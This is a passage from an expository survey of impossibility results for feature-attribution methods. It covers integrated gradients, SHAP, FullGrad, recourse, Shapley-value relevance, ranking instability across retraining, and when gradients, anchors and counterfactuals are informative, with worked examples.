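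The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the attributions added information. The test favoured the attributions in two ways. First, each correlation used only ten edits, including the five with the largest scores, which tends to produce a clearer ranking than a random sample. Second, removing an edit sets it to zero, the same baseline that integrated gradients used, and in an additive model the score exactly equals the effect of returning to the baseline.

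## Which other desirable properties of attributions conflict?

Theorem 3.3 covers only complete and linear methods. Other impossibility theorems show that some reasonable requirements for attribution scores cannot all be met at once, and several of these theorems apply to methods that Theorem 3.3 does not cover. These results limit how far a user can avoid problems by choosing a different method or asking a different question.

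### Slopes and totals

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that completeness conflicts with a property they call weak dependence. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies one linear function, $w \cdot x + b$, within each, where the weights $w$ are the slopes and the constant $b$ is the bias. Weak dependence requires two inputs in the same region to get the same scores. This seems natural because the same small change to either input changes the output by the same amount.

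A short proof shows that completeness in the usual sense conflicts with weak dependence. Within a region where the slopes are not all zero, the output changes as the input moves. Scores that sum to the output minus its baseline average must then change too, but weak dependence requires them to stay fixed.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result because they use a looser definition of "complete", which requires only that some formula recovers the output from the scores and the input. The gradient satisfies this definition in a ReLU network without biases, where the output equals the sum of each slope times its feature's value. With biases, a linear function of $D$ features has $D$ slopes and a bias, or $D + 1$ numbers, while an attribution has only $D$ scores. Two different linear functions must therefore have the same scores. The formula would then give both functions the same outputs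 throughout the region, which is impossible for two different linear functions.

The counting step requires the scores to vary continuously with the slopes and the bias, an assumption the paper does not state. Without it, a single score could encode two numbers by alternating their digits, so that a slope of 0.12 and a bias of 0.34 become a score of 0.1324. The omission matters little because nobody would want such a score.

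Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with integrated gradients. Their model returns $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the scores are $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The slope in $x_1$ is three times the slope in $x_2$ at both inputs, but $x_2$ gets the higher score at $(1.5, 1.5)$ because two thirds of the path from the baseline lies where $x_2$ has the larger slope. At $(4, 4)$, that fraction is only a quarter, so $x_1$ gets the higher score.

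Their way out is to report the biases as well. For a ReLU network with biases $b_1, \dots, b_F$,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_{k} b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

The slopes and bias terms are constant within each region, and together with the input they give the output exactly. In the earlier example of the network $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the slope is zero, so small changes to the input have no effect, and the whole output comes from the leading constant 1.

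The list of attributions that has both properties is much longer, with an entry for every bias in the network. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the entries into a single picture, FullGrad, which did better than its competitors in two tests that remove pixels. But they acknowledge that FullGrad cannot have both properties either, because it again has one score per pixel.

Scores that break weak dependence can still be informative. SHAP scores break it even in a linear model, yet a user can usually recover the model's slopes from them. Theorem 3.3 is about whether a user who knows little about the model can recover such information at all.

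### One neighbourhood or another

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes attribution as fitting a simple model, usually linear, to a complicated one and using the simple model's weights as the scores. The paper shows that eight popular methods do this but differ in the neighbourhood of inputs they use for the fit and in how they measure fit. SmoothGrad uses random points around the example, and the plain gradient is the limit as those points close in on the example. Integrated gradients uses the line from zero to the example. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by regression, use inputs in which some features keep their values and the rest are set to zero.

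Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when no simple model fits $f$ perfectly everywhere. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of the example, there is another in which its error reaches at least $d$. This is because the explanation is itself a simple model, so its error must be at least $d$ at some input. The line segment from the example to that input is the new neighbourhood.

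For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the simple models be straight lines. The line with the smallest maximum error is the constant $1/2$, whose maximum error is $1/2$. At $x = 0.5$, the gradient gives the tangent $x - 0.25$. The tangent's error is at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1 from that point, but it is 2.25 at $x = -1$.

This result is modest. The theorem concerns the largest error in a neighbourhood, not the average, so a single point with a large error at the neighbourhood's edge is enough, and that edge may be far from the example. A user who cares only about small changes around 0.5 has no reason to reject the tangent. The theorem is also vacuous when the model is linear, because $d$ is then zero.

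The theorem is more useful for explaining why attribution methods disagree, and why tests of them do too. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 national indicators, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when the researchers set the features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise.

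Han and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the neighbourhood before the method, and suggest checking that the method recovers the model when the model belongs to the simple class. For a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP return each weight times the feature's value. Methods that only switch features on and off can also miss a feature's local effect entirely. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so switching the feature off by changing $x$ from 1 to 0 has no effect, although the slope at $x = 1$ is $-\pi$.

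This conflict arises when Han and colleagues vary the neighbourhood for a fixed model, so stating a neighbourhood removes it. The conflict in Theorem 3.3 remains, because there the model varies while the neighbourhood stays fixed.

### Advice that works and advice that is stable

Suppose a lender has fixed the neighbourhood because applicants can change their features only by a limited amount. The lender wants its advice to work and wants nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no attribution method can achieve both goals.

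They treat the scores as a direction in which to move. A person at $x$ can reach any $y$ within a distance $\delta$, possibly with restrictions such as a fixed age. A utility function $u(x, y)$ measures how much the person gains from the change, and a gain of at least $\tau$ satisfies them. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable $y$ would satisfy the person, the scores point towards one:

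$$\phi(x) = \alpha(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some reachable } y \text{ with } u(x, y) \ge \tau.$$

This definition is lenient because it accepts any successful direction, lets the vector of scores have any length, and allows any scores when no reachable change would satisfy the person. The stability requirement is that the scores are continuous in $x$, so they do not jump as $x$ changes.

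Each property is easy to achieve alone. Attributions that give every input the same scores are continuous. A counterfactual explanation finds the nearest input with a satisfactory outcome, and it is recourse sensitive because it points to a solution whenever one is within reach.

### The conflict on a parabola

Take $f(x) = x^2$ with a single feature. Each person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move by at most 1.2. Whichever way they go, a move that succeeds at all also succeeds at the full distance, so it is enough to compare the gains from moving 1.2 left and 1.2 right:

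$$(x - 1.2)^2 - x^2 = 1.44 - 2.4x, \qquad (x + 1.2)^2 - x^2 = 1.44 + 2.4x.$$

| Starting point | Gain from moving left | Gain from moving right | Advice that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.64 | 0.24 | Left |
| −0.1 | 1.68 | 1.20 | Either |
| 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Either |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.68 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 2.64 | Right |

The score must be negative at −0.5 and positive at 0.5, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. Everyone in that range could reach the target by moving one way or the other, but a score of zero gives no direction. So a continuous score gives no direction to at least one person who has recourse.

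Moving left works up to $x = 0.44/2.4 \approx 0.183$, and moving right works from $-0.183$ onwards. If the score is correct everywhere except at its zero, that zero must lie between these two points, so the person who gets no advice would succeed by moving either way. SmoothGrad returns exactly $2x$ here, so that person is at 0.

A failure at one point may not matter much, since there may be nobody at exactly 0. The definition does not depend on the length of the scores, so $1000x$ is also continuous everywhere and correct everywhere except at 0, although few people would call advice that changes so quickly stable.

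The failure is larger if the scores must give the distance to move. A person at 0 must move by at least 1, and people at −0.5 and 0.5 must move by at least 0.62. Continuous advice would have to pass through every amount between 0.62 to the left and 0.62 to the right. These moves are all too short for anyone between −0.5 and 0.5, so the advice would fail for a whole interval of people.

Giving up continuity does less harm in this example than giving up recourse. The rule "go left if $x$ is below 0, otherwise go right" works for everyone. People at −0.01 and 0.01 receive opposite advice, but either direction would work for both of them. Fokkema and colleagues also think recourse should take priority when the two properties conflict.

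### How general the recourse theorem is

The parabola illustrates a general conflict, which Theorem 3 in Fokkema and colleagues' paper establishes for every $\delta > 0$ and every utility that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. The utility must allow at least one starting output that is unsatisfactory but can be improved, and there must be enough room to change the inputs.

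The proof uses a valley-shaped model whose output is unsatisfactory on the flat floor and satisfactory on both sides. People near either end of the floor can reach only the nearer side, while people in the middle can reach both. The rest of the argument is the same as for the parabola. When there are many features, the model's output varies along only one direction.

The proof does not depend on how a method computes its scores, so it covers the plain gradient, LIME and counterfactual explanations as well as SHAP and integrated gradients. In one example, a model with two features approves everyone outside a circle of radius 1. The nearest approved point is straight outwards, so people on opposite sides of the centre are advised to move in opposite directions. No choice of advice at the centre makes the advice continuous there. The centre is as far from the decision boundary as a rejected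 applicant can be, so the problem is not limited to borderline cases.

Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired a more practical example. The model accepts a picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For a picture with no contrast, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave every pixel a very small negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive one. Following either would darken or brighten the whole picture without changing the contrast. The user could have got the picture accepted by darkening only the background.

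Some failures affect many more inputs than continuity requires. For $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the score $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at $x = 2$ who can move by 1 and wants to lower the output must move right, but the negative score points left. The same happens to everyone to the right of $\delta$. A continuous method could give all of them correct advice.

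### When both properties are possible

For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly when the conflict occurs. Let $L$ be the set of people who can succeed by moving left, $R$ the set who can succeed by moving right, and $O$ the set who are already satisfied. Theorem 9 says that a continuous, recourse-sensitive score exists if and only if one can give everyone in these sets an instruction that works for them ("left", "right" or "stay") such that:

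- the "left" and "right" groups are separated, which means that neither group contains a point that the other group comes arbitrarily close to;
- neither of these groups contains a point that the "stay" group comes arbitrarily close to.

On the parabola with a reach of 1.2, $L$ contains every point up to 0.183, $R$ contains every point from −0.183 upward, and $O$ is empty. Together $L$ and $R$ cover the line, but neither covers it alone. The points assigned "left" and those assigned "right" touch wherever the assignment switches, so no continuous score exists.

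With a reach of 0.9, $L$ ends at about −0.106 and $R$ begins at about 0.106. Nobody between these points can gain 1, so the score can pass through zero there, and $\phi(x) = x$ has both properties. A longer reach can also remove the conflict if the applicants are similar enough. If they are all between −0.5 and 0.5 and can move by 1.62, moving left works for everyone, and a constant score of −1 has both properties.

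Theorem 11 extends the characterisation to several features when a person can change only one of them. Each feature then has its own "raise" and "lower" groups, and all the groups must be separated from one another. Suppose one applicant can succeed only by earning more, another only by reducing debt, and everyone on a path between them has recourse. Each person's scores can be nonzero for only one feature, so somewhere on the path, as the advice changes from income to debt, all the scores must be zero.

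When people can change all their features and want a favourable classification, a simple sufficient condition is that the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points (Theorem 5). Everyone then has a unique nearest approved point, which changes continuously with their features. Linear classifiers meet this condition, as does a model that approves people inside a circle, but the earlier model that approves people outside the circle does not. Fokkema and colleagues expect most models in use to be too complicated for such conditions.

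### Giving several options

Another way out, suggested by Fokkema and colleagues, is to replace the single list of scores with the set of all directions that provide recourse. On the parabola, people below −0.183 would see "left", people above 0.183 would see "right", and people in between would see both. Every option works, and people close enough together always share at least one.

The set still changes abruptly at −0.183 and 0.183, so stability needs a definition suited to sets. One candidate is upper hemicontinuity, which here means that a small enough move away from any point may remove options but not add any. The sets on the parabola satisfy it. Fokkema and colleagues present the proposal as preliminary. With many features, the set can contain infinitely many directions, and someone would have to decide which to show an applicant.

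They also suggest giving the advice in terms of more abstract features. If $z = x^2$, the parabola is linear in $z$, and "increase $z$" is correct for everyone. For the rejected photograph, the equivalent advice is "increase the contrast". This advice is stable because it lets the user choose between a darker and a lighter background.

Unlike the user in Theorem 3.3, the method here can have complete information about the model. The conflict appears only when one compares the advice given to different people.

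### Logical relevance

People also use scores to decide which features deserve attention. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare this use of Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the example's values keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

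Equivalently, a feature is irrelevant if it never belongs to a minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction. A set is minimal if changing only some of its features would not alter the prediction.

One of their examples has four features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 for 0111, 1010 and all four inputs that begin with 11, and 0 for the other ten. The input to be explained is 0011, where the output is 0. Fixing features 1 and 2 is sufficient to guarantee this output, because no input that begins with 00 returns 1. Fixing features 2 and 4 is also sufficient. There are no other minimal sufficient sets, so feature 3 is irrelevant and the other three are relevant.

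If the baseline gives all 16 inputs equal weight, the Shapley values are as follows. The last column belongs to an alternative definition.

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value | Shapley value with sufficiency as payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| 2 | Yes | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | No | 1/12 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 1/6 |

The irrelevant feature 3 gets a nonzero score, while the relevant feature 4 gets zero. Fixing feature 4 raises the average output from 1/8 to 1/4 if feature 1 is already fixed, but lowers it from 1/8 to 0 if feature 2 is already fixed. Over all the orders in which the features can be fixed, such effects cancel. Fixing feature 3 before the others raises the average output from 3/8 to 1/2, and fixing it later never lowers the average.

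A single example is enough to prove that misranking can happen, but Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above a small minimum. A four-feature example of misranking can be enlarged to any greater number of features, because adding features that the model ignores changes neither the Shapley values of the original four nor their relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the results to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes, and a journal article, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024), continues the argument.

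How much this matters depends on what the ranking is used for. It misleads someone looking for changes that would alter the prediction, because changing feature 2 alone or features 1 and 4 together is enough, and neither change involves feature 3. But feature 3 does affect the model's average output, which the Shapley value measures, so SHAP can again be defended as measuring something different.

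The proofs also do not show how often misranking occurs in trained models, so they do not justify the prediction in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that using Shapley values in high-risk domains will "inevitably" lead people to overlook important features. Separately, the paper reports experiments in which exact Shapley values had little or no correlation with the output of the SHAP software.

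One remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff. The new payoff is 1 if a set of features is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant feature scores above zero, because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set. In the example, feature 2 gets the largest share because both minimal sufficient sets contain it.

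Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) likewise argue in *The Explanation Game* that the problem is the current definition of SHAP scores, not Shapley values themselves, and they propose a replacement. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists other proposals, including one that borrows measures of voting power from political theory. Definitions based on sufficiency can require a lot of computation, because a set of features is sufficient only if every input that shares its values gets the same prediction. This is easy to check for 16 inputs but can be very hard for a large model.

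Theorem 3.3 does not cover this example because the features take only two values. Feature 4 scores zero only because its effect depends on the other features, as with the trial criteria. The counterexamples behind Theorem 3.3 do not require any such interactions.

### Rankings that change with retraining

All the conflicts so far arise within one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when someone trains the model again. They study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a dataset, and ask for three properties:

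- **Faithful:** if feature $j$ has a higher importance than feature $k$ in a model, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.

Suppose income is more important than debt in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking must put one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

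The proof assumes only that two models order a pair of features differently. Collinearity (strong correlation between features) helps explain why such models exist. If two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles in a model produces another model that is equally accurate on average but reverses their importances. A training procedure that treats the features alike will then produce each order half the time.

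The theorem follows directly from its definitions, so its practical importance depends on how often rankings actually change. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 boosted-tree models on each with different random seeds. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

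The 68% is therefore a share of datasets, not of features or rankings. A dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs counts even if only one of them switches, which partly explains why the rate is high among datasets with many features. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but they give two conflicting estimates, 60% and 32%, of the chance of detecting one. The figure could also be too high, because with only 20 models a pair whose true rate is just below 10% can exceed the threshold by chance.

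Individual datasets show that instability requires features to be similarly important as well as correlated. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their importance ranking switched at a rate of 48%, out of a maximum of 50%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

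It also requires something to vary between training runs. Without random sampling of rows or columns, the boosted-tree software produced the same model for every seed, so the ranking could change only if someone altered the data or the settings.

Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for the rejection would have depended on which model the lender used. The correlations were chosen in advance, so this shows that the effect can be this large but doesn't measure its size at real lenders.

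Caraker and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving up a complete ranking of features. They average the importances over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features that they cannot tell apart. They use a statistical test to decide which differences are large enough to report. The ties are necessary because, if two features are truly interchangeable, averaging shrinks the difference between them but chance still determines its sign.

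For the perimeter and area of tumour cells, averaging alone worked slowly. The order still switched at a rate of 29.8% with averages over 25 models. The rate fell to zero with averages over 50, but only 50 models were trained in total, so this is weak evidence that another 50 would give the same order.

An average over retrained models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, because the single model that made the decision may have relied heavily on a feature that the average ranks lower. Caraker and colleagues recognise this difference and intend their method for the scientist's purpose.

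Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. It addresses a separate problem from the result about rankings. Averaging can make a ranking reproducible, but it does not show whether raising a feature would raise the output for a particular person. Conversely, a method that described each model's local behaviour perfectly would still give different answers for two models that behave differently.

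## How simple must a model be for an explanation to be informative?

Theorem 3.3 shows that attribution scores can't settle a question about a model such as whether its output rises with income. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask instead whether an explanation rules out any predictions for other inputs that were still possible given the model's prediction at the example. The answer depends on how complicated the model might be. The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, and the revised version is dated November 30, 2026.

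### What counts as informative

The user again begins with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that they consider possible. They learn the prediction $f(x)$ at the example $x$, and then an explanation $E(f, x)$, such as a gradient or a list of SHAP scores. Each step can shrink the set of possible models:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x) = E(f, x)\}.$$

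An explanation is non-trivial if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is smaller than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, so that it rules out at least one model. Being informative is a stricter condition. When $n$ new inputs are drawn at random from the population, there must be a positive chance that the explanation rules out some list of outputs for them, meaning that a model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ gives that list but no model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ does.

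Suppose the user knows that a one-feature model is a straight line and that its output at 2 is 5. The output at 4 could still be anything. If the user then learns that the gradient is 3, the output at 4 must be 11, so the gradient is informative. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is accurate but trivial.

Gradients of shallow decision trees are non-trivial but uninformative. A tree's output is constant within each group of inputs, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between groups, where it doesn't exist. A gradient of zero therefore rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at the example. It doesn't rule out any predictions on the new inputs, because moving that boundary slightly gives a tree with the same predictions and a gradient of zero at the example. Suppose the applicant earns 50 (in thousands of dollars) and a tree separates incomes below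 50 from the rest. If the nearest lower income among the new inputs is 48.7, moving the boundary to 49 changes none of the predictions, and the new tree has a gradient of zero at 50.

The 2025 version defined an explanation as informative if it lowered the Rademacher complexity of the set of possible models. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels of 1 and −1. The revised version keeps the earlier definition as a stricter requirement that implies the new one.

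Günther and colleagues apply the definition to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that the example satisfies, such as "income above 40,000 and at most two loans", together with the rule's precision. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that the model puts in the same class as the example. A counterfactual explanation is another input that the model puts in a different class.

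| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree | Functions with bounded, slowly changing gradients; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth; additive models built from them | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
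| Anchor with precision 1 | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a known limit on steepness |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

### Gradients

Theorem 5.2 shows that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions. Given any model $g$ in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ and any $n$ new inputs, we can draw a ball around the example that is small enough to contain none of them. Near the centre, we replace $g$ with the true model $f$, and join the two smoothly before the edge. The new model has the same gradient as $f$ at the example and the same outputs as $g$ at all the new inputs, so knowing the gradient rules out none of the outputs that models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ can give at those inputs.

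Limiting the steepness of the model doesn't help. The function $\sin(1000t)/1000$ has a slope of 1 at $t = 0$ and is never steeper than that, but its output stays between −0.001 and 0.001. Adding this function to a model can change the model's gradient at a point while barely changing its output.

What matters is how fast the gradient can change, which one can express with the idea of a Lipschitz function. A function $h$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

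$$|h(x) - h(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

A model is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A decision tree with a jump isn't Lipschitz for any $L$, because its output changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance. The wiggle is Lipschitz with constant 1, but its slope is Lipschitz only with a constant of at least 1,000.

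Gradients are informative if their size is at most some known $\alpha$ and they are Lipschitz with a known constant $\beta$. Proposition 3.5 in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper also requires this kind of limit. If the slope at the example $x$ is $s$, the output at a distance $h$ is within $\beta h^2/2$ of $f(x) + sh$. Suppose $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 4$ and $h = 0.25$. Before the explanation, the output could change by between −0.5 and 0.5 over this distance. If the explanation gives a slope of 1, the change must be between 0.125 and 0.375.

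A model can be close to linear and still have uninformative gradients. Günther and colleagues consider differentiable models that stay within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function but can fluctuate freely inside that band. The gradient at a point may reflect only a local fluctuation, so it doesn't rule out any predictions.

SHAP works well on these models. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a feature is 2 above its baseline average. The wiggles can change the feature's SHAP score by at most 0.02, so dividing the score by 2 gives the linear function's coefficient to within 0.01. SHAP is therefore the better choice here for a user who wants the overall trend. This shows that no single notion of simplicity suits every method.

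### SHAP on deep trees

Theorem 6.2 shows that SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even though it, unlike a gradient, uses outputs from across the whole population.

With two features and an example at $(2, 3)$, the SHAP scores depend only on the outputs on the lines $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$ and on the average output over the baseline. If the features vary continuously, a random input has zero probability of lying exactly on either line. A deep enough tree can therefore keep $f$'s outputs on the two lines, match $g$'s outputs in small boxes around the new inputs, and output a constant elsewhere that restores the average.

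A similar construction, with narrow intervals in place of boxes, extends the result to additive models made of one unlimited tree per feature.

The proof needs some freedom in choosing the constant that restores the average. An exception arises when outputs can't exceed 1, the prediction is 1, and the SHAP scores sum to zero. The average output must then also be 1, so the model must return 1 for almost everyone, and SHAP reveals nearly the whole model.

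### Counting leaves

SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth 2 applies at most two tests to any input, so it sorts inputs into at most four groups, called leaves, and every input in a leaf receives the same output.

Suppose a model has one feature, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the baseline distribution is uniform over that range. For an example at 0.30, the model's output and the feature's SHAP score are both 0. By completeness, the model's average output is also 0.

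Before seeing the score, the user had to allow for outputs of −1, 1 and 1 at new inputs 0.28, 0.29 and 0.31. Together with the example, the outputs from left to right would be −1, 1, 0 and 1. Each output differs from the next, so the tree would need all four leaves and a boundary in each gap. It would have no boundaries left elsewhere, so it would return −1 for everything below 0.28 and 1 for everything above 0.31. Its average would then be between 0.40 and 0.44, which contradicts the score, so the user can now rule out this combination of outputs.

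A tree of depth 3 can avoid the contradiction. It has up to eight leaves, so it can produce the same three outputs and then return about 0.16 instead of 1 above 0.5, which brings the average back to 0. This argument needs seven new inputs to rule out a combination for depth 3, and $2^K - 1$ for depth $K$.

The constraint therefore weakens quickly as trees get deeper. At depth 10, the argument rules out combinations of 1,023 outputs. The constraint is even weaker for boosted trees, because a sum of 100 trees of depth 6 can be equivalent to a single tree of depth 600. SHAP is formally informative for such a model, but nobody could use the information.

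Dependence between features can also make SHAP uninformative, even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal and a model that is constant on each cell of a known grid, with a known average output of zero. Marginal SHAP runs the model on mixed inputs such as $(0.2, 0.7)$, which never occur. Depending on the model's outputs there, the SHAP scores can be any pair that adds up to the prediction, whatever the model does on inputs that do occur.

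### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor covers a whole region, but whether it is informative depends on whether it allows exceptions (Theorem 7.1).

Suppose an anchor has a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of the applicants who satisfy its rule get the same decision as the example. The other 5% could be anywhere in the region the rule covers. For any 20 new applicants who satisfy the rule, there is a deep tree that makes all 20 exceptions. It places tiny boxes around them, containing less than 5% of the region's applicants in total, and adds enough exceptions elsewhere to bring the precision to exactly 95%. The anchor is therefore uninformative.

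An anchor with precision 1 rules out such boxes, because any new applicant who satisfies the rule must get the same decision, however deep the tree is. But *Probabilistic Linear Explanations (2026)* notes that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction is computationally hard for both random forests and neural networks, and that the Anchors algorithm is only a heuristic.

Theorem 8.1 concerns a similar divide among counterfactuals. Software usually searches for a nearby input with a different classification and doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. Such a counterfactual reveals the classification of one point, but a flexible model can change its output immediately around that point. The nearest counterfactual is informative because no closer input has a different classification. A rejected applicant learns that any smaller change, in any direction, would still lead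 to rejection.

An arbitrary counterfactual becomes informative if the model is Lipschitz with a known constant. Suppose the lender approves scores of at least 0, the applicant has a score of −0.6, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per thousand dollars. The counterfactual would be approved, so its score is at least 0, and anyone within six thousand dollars of it must score above −0.6. Before the explanation, the whole population could have scored −0.6. The printed proof uses the counterfactual's score, which the explanation doesn't reveal, but the applicant's score works in its place.

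### Asking for more explanations

The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations (Theorem 10.1), so a user can't avoid them by requesting explanations for 1,000 applicants.

For gradients, one can draw a separate small ball around each of the 1,000 examples and alter the model inside it. For SHAP, a random input still has no chance of falling on the lines through the 1,000 examples, and all the explanations reveal the same average output. Counterfactuals add 1,000 more points, which a flexible model can fit.

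Anchors are an exception if their regions overlap. Suppose one rule covers 20% of the population with 95% precision, so its exceptions make up 1% of the population. A narrower rule inside it predicts the same decision and covers 4% of the population with 75% precision, so its exceptions also make up 1%. The wider rule therefore has no exceptions outside the narrower one.

A guarantee about a region can be informative even when a finite list of explanations isn't. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable gradient as one given with a radius $r$ and a constant $\delta$, where the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $\delta$ within $r$ of the example. This is informative even if the user otherwise knows only that the model's slopes are bounded.

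The results support a broader conjecture by Günther and colleagues, that a model with useful local explanations everywhere must already be simple. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) provides related evidence. It bounds a model's average error on new data by its training error, the error of simple local approximations to it, and a term for the complexity of those approximations. This term includes a factor that ranges from 1, if all the neighbourhoods coincide, to the square root of the number of training examples, if none overlap. At the upper end, the factor cancels the usual benefit of more data. Good local approximations are therefore evidence of simplicity only if they hold over neighbourhoods wide enough to overlap.

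### How the results relate to Theorem 3.3

Günther and colleagues don't assume completeness or linearity, so their results cover methods that Theorem 3.3 doesn't. They leave integrated gradients open because it uses slopes along a whole path. But their proof for gradients also works for integrated gradients when there is a single baseline input and at least two features. A random input has probability zero of lying on the line from the baseline to the example, so a model can equal $f$ in a thin tube around that line and still equal $g$ at the new inputs.

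An uninformative explanation also leads to a bound like the one in Theorem 3.3. For any two lists of outputs for the new inputs that are both possible given the prediction, each list has a model with this same explanation. By the same argument as in that theorem's proof, the specificity and sensitivity of any test based on the explanation then sum to at most 1.

But this bound concerns inputs drawn at random, while Bilodeau and colleagues ask what happens when one feature of one example changes. An explanation could list the model's output for every possible income, with the applicant's other features held fixed. The applicant could then see exactly what a raise would do. Yet the explanation would be uninformative for continuous functions, because a random person almost never matches the applicant in every feature except income. The smallest change to a single feature that reverses a decision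 is uninformative for the same reason, although an applicant may want to know it.

Conversely, a SHAP score can be informative without showing whether the model rises or falls at the example. This happens with the earlier rising and falling models, where the example is at 0 and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, if the output can't change by more than 1 per unit. A score of 0 at an output of 0 then rules out a model that returns 0.9 at both −0.9 and 0.9. Such a model would have to climb as steeply as possible in both directions from 0, so its average output would be at least 0.49 instead of 0.

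One advantage of the newer framework is that its positive results match its negative ones. Günther and colleagues identify assumptions weaker than linearity under which an explanation rules something out.

### Weaknesses of the definition

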